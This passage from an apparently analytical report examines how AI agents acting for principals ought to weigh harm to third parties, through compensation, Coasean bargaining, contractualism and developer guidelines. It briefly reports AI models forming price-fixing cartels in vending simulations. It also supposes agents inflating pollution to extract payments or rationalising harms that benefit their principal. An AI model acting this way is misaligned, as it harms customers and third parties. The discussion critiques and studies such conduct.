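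An agent that paid compensation for every harm it did would satisfy the no-harm rule, and could do things the rule would forbid without compensation. Tomašev and colleagues describe a case in which two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency for agents. The assistant that gave way spends the money on something its user cares about more, so nobody has to decide whose holiday matters more.

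In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, though they leave open whether people will be better off overall. They mention "pay-per-crawl", an existing service from the network company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for visits. A small site overloaded by web crawlers can then recover what the traffic costs it without a general theory of how many visits are too many.

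But by making it easier to act, agents can create harm as well as help settle it. When agents write tailored job applications for almost nothing, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues also note that agents don't give up time of their own to negotiate, so they can start earlier and go on for longer. That helps patient people reach a deal, but it presumably also helps anyone who wants to hold out for more.

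Holdouts are the hardest practical problem. Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs the consent of every homeowner nearby. To stop any one of them from naming an absurd price, the homeowners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines these sums into one offer. Krier says that homeowners do best to answer honestly, because an exaggerated figure might prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway.

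This can't work as well as he suggests. Suppose nine homeowners would each accept £1,000, the tenth wants £5,000, and the developer would pay up to £20,000. The deal is worth making, because £14,000 in total would satisfy all ten. But if all ten must receive the same price and nobody may lose, the price has to be £5,000 each, or £50,000 in total, and the deal fails. If the club pays each person the figure they entered, the total falls to £14,000, but everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem describes the same difficulty for one buyer and one seller. The difficulty comes from private information, which faster bargaining doesn't remove.

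Krier's other remedies are fees. People who claim a high price would regularly pay a percentage of it, and a group that blocks a project would have to reimburse those who would have benefited. These fees would discourage bluffing, but they would also charge a homeowner who really does love her view for keeping what she already has, so the scheme as a whole would no longer be a Pareto improvement. Krier might reply that the extra housing justifies this, but then the argument rests on the total benefit.

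Krier acknowledges other limits. Somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and he would begin with existing law and change it through democratic politics. A poor farmer who needs cash might sell a factory the right to pollute at a low price, and Krier suggests vouchers so that everyone can at least afford a good agent. He thinks some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, should not have a price, and he leaves those to the state. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* also points out that Coase's theorem does not establish whether the resulting distribution is fair.

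There is little practical evidence so far. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier's essay, in which agents are meant to introduce people to each other at an event and negotiate community decisions.

If the agent that cut its price had to compensate its rival for the loss of 250, its principal's gain would not be enough, since that is only 110 even with the extra buyers. The agent would have to collect the rest from its customers, who would then be paying their old supplier for the right to leave. If firms could count on such payments, people would have an incentive to open shops just to be paid off.

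### Payments to the party that does the harm

In much of the technical work on payments between learning agents, the party that does the harm receives the money. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, considers one party whose actions affect another. The affected party can offer payments but doesn't know what the first party wants. An insurer that gives discounts to careful customers is in this position.

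In the first phase, the payer offers various sums to estimate the smallest payment that gets the other party to choose each action in each situation. In the second, the payer uses those payments to steer the other party's behaviour while learning which behaviour is best. Helou proves that the average shortfall from the highest possible total payoff shrinks towards zero over time. The theorem assumes that the other party learns to act in its own interest reasonably well, whatever payments it faces, and that every situation comes up often enough.

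He illustrates the idea with an agent that moves along a line towards a goal. It can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that reduces the accumulated pollution. Without payments, the agent learned to go fast. Paying it the same subsidy for the detour in every situation reduced pollution and raised the total payoff. This subsidy was much cruder than the two-phase method, so the simulation supports the general case for incentives more than it tests the theorem.

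As a standard of conduct for the agent, though, this wrongly makes the victim pay the polluter to do less harm. The payment can still be a Pareto improvement if the baseline is a polluted status quo, but an agent that knew about such payments might pollute more at first to raise the price of stopping. We can't detect this problem from the total payoff, because payments cancel out when we add the two sides together.

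### Doing what people would agree to

Someone harmed by fumes might object to putting any price on that harm. Under standards based on agreement, that objection counts. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. People can object to a principle because it exposes them to harm, is unfair or leaves them at somebody else's mercy, so they aren't limited to comparing payoffs.

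An agent can't stop to negotiate with everyone it affects. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that an agent should approximate the agreement people would reach, and put more effort into doing so when more is at stake. Following an established rule is often enough, because many rules already reflect what people have found acceptable. In an unfamiliar case, the agent might imagine what the parties would agree to. When the stakes are high and there is time, it can ask them.

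The approach does well on several cases that are difficult for the no-harm rule. In the message network, every agent both sends and forwards packets. A sender gains 20 when a packet is delivered, and an agent loses 1 by forwarding one. Agents therefore have reason to accept a rule that everyone forwards, except those that forward more than 20 packets for each one they send. The others could easily exempt or compensate those agents. Price competition also passes, because the owner of the rival shop benefits from it as a customer of other shops. A cartel fails if the buyers must also agree to it.

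Appealing to agreement works less well when people's interests conflict and no custom settles the matter. Suppose A and B have to agree on one of the five outcomes, but neither knows which of the two players they will be. The economist John Harsanyi defended the view that each would choose the outcome with the highest average payoff. That is S, with an average of 6.5, compared with 6 for R and 5 for Q. John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society in such ignorance would try to make the worst position as good as possible, which here leads to Q. If the two know who they are and bargain from P, maximising the Nash product leads to R. The outcome A and B would agree to depends on what the agent assumes about the negotiation, so appealing to agreement adds little here to the earlier choice between welfare functions.

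The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection to Rawls. He argued that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract, so it can't bind anyone as a real one does. An agent that takes someone's parking space doesn't obtain their consent by explaining that they would have agreed. The danger of wrongly assuming agreement is greater if the agent works for the person who benefits, since it will be imagining the other side's half of the negotiation. At the very least, an agent should give more weight to an actual refusal than to agreement it has only imagined.

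Actual consent has the opposite weakness, because people in a bad position will agree to bad terms, as the stranded driver did in accepting the £900 tow. Scanlon's version can handle this, since drivers could reasonably reject a principle that allows such prices when a much lower one would cover the operator's costs. But the result then depends on what counts as reasonable, which an agent would need to judge much as a thoughtful person does.

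### What developers tell their models

Developers have already had to give their models some instructions on this. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, on the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. The constitution says Claude should be honest and considerate towards non-principals, such as the other side in a negotiation, and care about their wellbeing, but shouldn't represent their interests.

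The constitution generally asks Claude to weigh harms against benefits. Relevant factors include how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, whether those at risk have consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly or only make it easier for somebody else. A few absolute prohibitions apply whatever the benefits. Anthropic also wants Claude to act, where it can, in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. The document recommends the golden rule and Rawls's veil of ignorance as aids.

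The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* are closer to the law of agency. The assistant must be honest with its principals. When it deals with a third party on a user's behalf, it should regard itself as an extension of the user and follow the user's reasonable instructions, while avoiding harm to the third party. Under a separate passage, agents that act in the world should control unintended side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse.

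Neither document adopts the no-harm rule as defined here. The *Model Spec* comes close with its phrase about avoiding harm to third parties, but it gives no general baseline. A seller who gets a poor price from a user's assistant is worse off than if the assistant had been more generous, but OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to count that as harm. Anthropic's text avoids the problem by relying on judgement, which makes it more flexible but harder for an outsider to check. The two would probably lead to the same result in most of this report's cases, allowing an agent to bargain hard and keep its principal's limit secret but not to defraud the other side. They might differ over the £900 tow, which is harder to reconcile with consideration for the driver than with following an operator's reasonable instructions.

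A written standard also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude models were among those that formed price-fixing cartels in Andon Labs' vending simulations, and it is hard to see how the customers could reasonably have accepted that.

### The no-harm rule as a filter

The no-harm rule might still be useful as a first step. An agent could discard every option that puts somebody below the baseline and choose among the rest by another standard. With P as the baseline, this is what happens in the five-outcome example:

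| Standard | Choice without the filter | Choice with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic sense of self, full weight | S | R |
| Kaldor–Hicks, without payment | S | R |
| Agreement in ignorance, highest average | S | R |
| Agreement in ignorance, best worst position | Q | Q |

The filter removes the option that leaves B with −1, and the other standard gives a reason to choose between R and Q, which the rule lacks. That standard also gives an agent a reason to do more than avoid harm. In the message network, if the sender's baseline is that the packet fails, the filter lets the intermediary either forward the packet or drop it. A small concern for the sender then leads the intermediary to forward it.

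The filter can also protect the agent's own principal. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma must get at least their security level of 1. The agent then can't defect against a cooperator, because the other player would get 0, or cooperate with a defector, because its own principal would get 0. So an elastic agent would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors at any weight, and the strange behaviour at weights between 1/9 and 2/3 would disappear. But the same protection would stop an agent from forwarding packets, since each one lowers its principal's payoff by 1. The principal would have to let the agent give up a limited amount of payoff for small favours, and the size of that limit is another weight on other people's interests.

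When combined with compensation, the filter identifies whom the agent has to pay and how much it takes to bring each loser back to the baseline. An option that fails the filter can pass once it includes these payments. For instance, if payoffs work like money, A could hand over 5.5 of its 14 at S, leaving A with 8.5 and B with 4.5, which is better for both than R.

A filter that permanently removes options still has all the problems with baselines. It forbids the ordinary price cut if its baseline is the status quo, and it forbids the bank's agent to freeze a thief's account. Combining the filter with agreement would soften it. An option that leaves somebody below the baseline would then need a justification that the person could reasonably accept. Most actions harm nobody and would need no justification, so the agent could spend its effort on the rest, much as Levine and colleagues recommend.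 The price cut would be allowed because shopkeepers are customers too. Freezing the account would also be allowed, since the thief presumably wants a bank that protects his own savings from other thieves.

The softer version gives up the rule's main attraction, that a stranger could check whether the agent had followed it. An agent allowed to harm people when it has a good enough justification will sometimes convince itself that it has one, particularly if its principal stands to gain. For harms that are severe or hard to undo, it seems safer to keep the rule strict or to require the agent to get actual consent.
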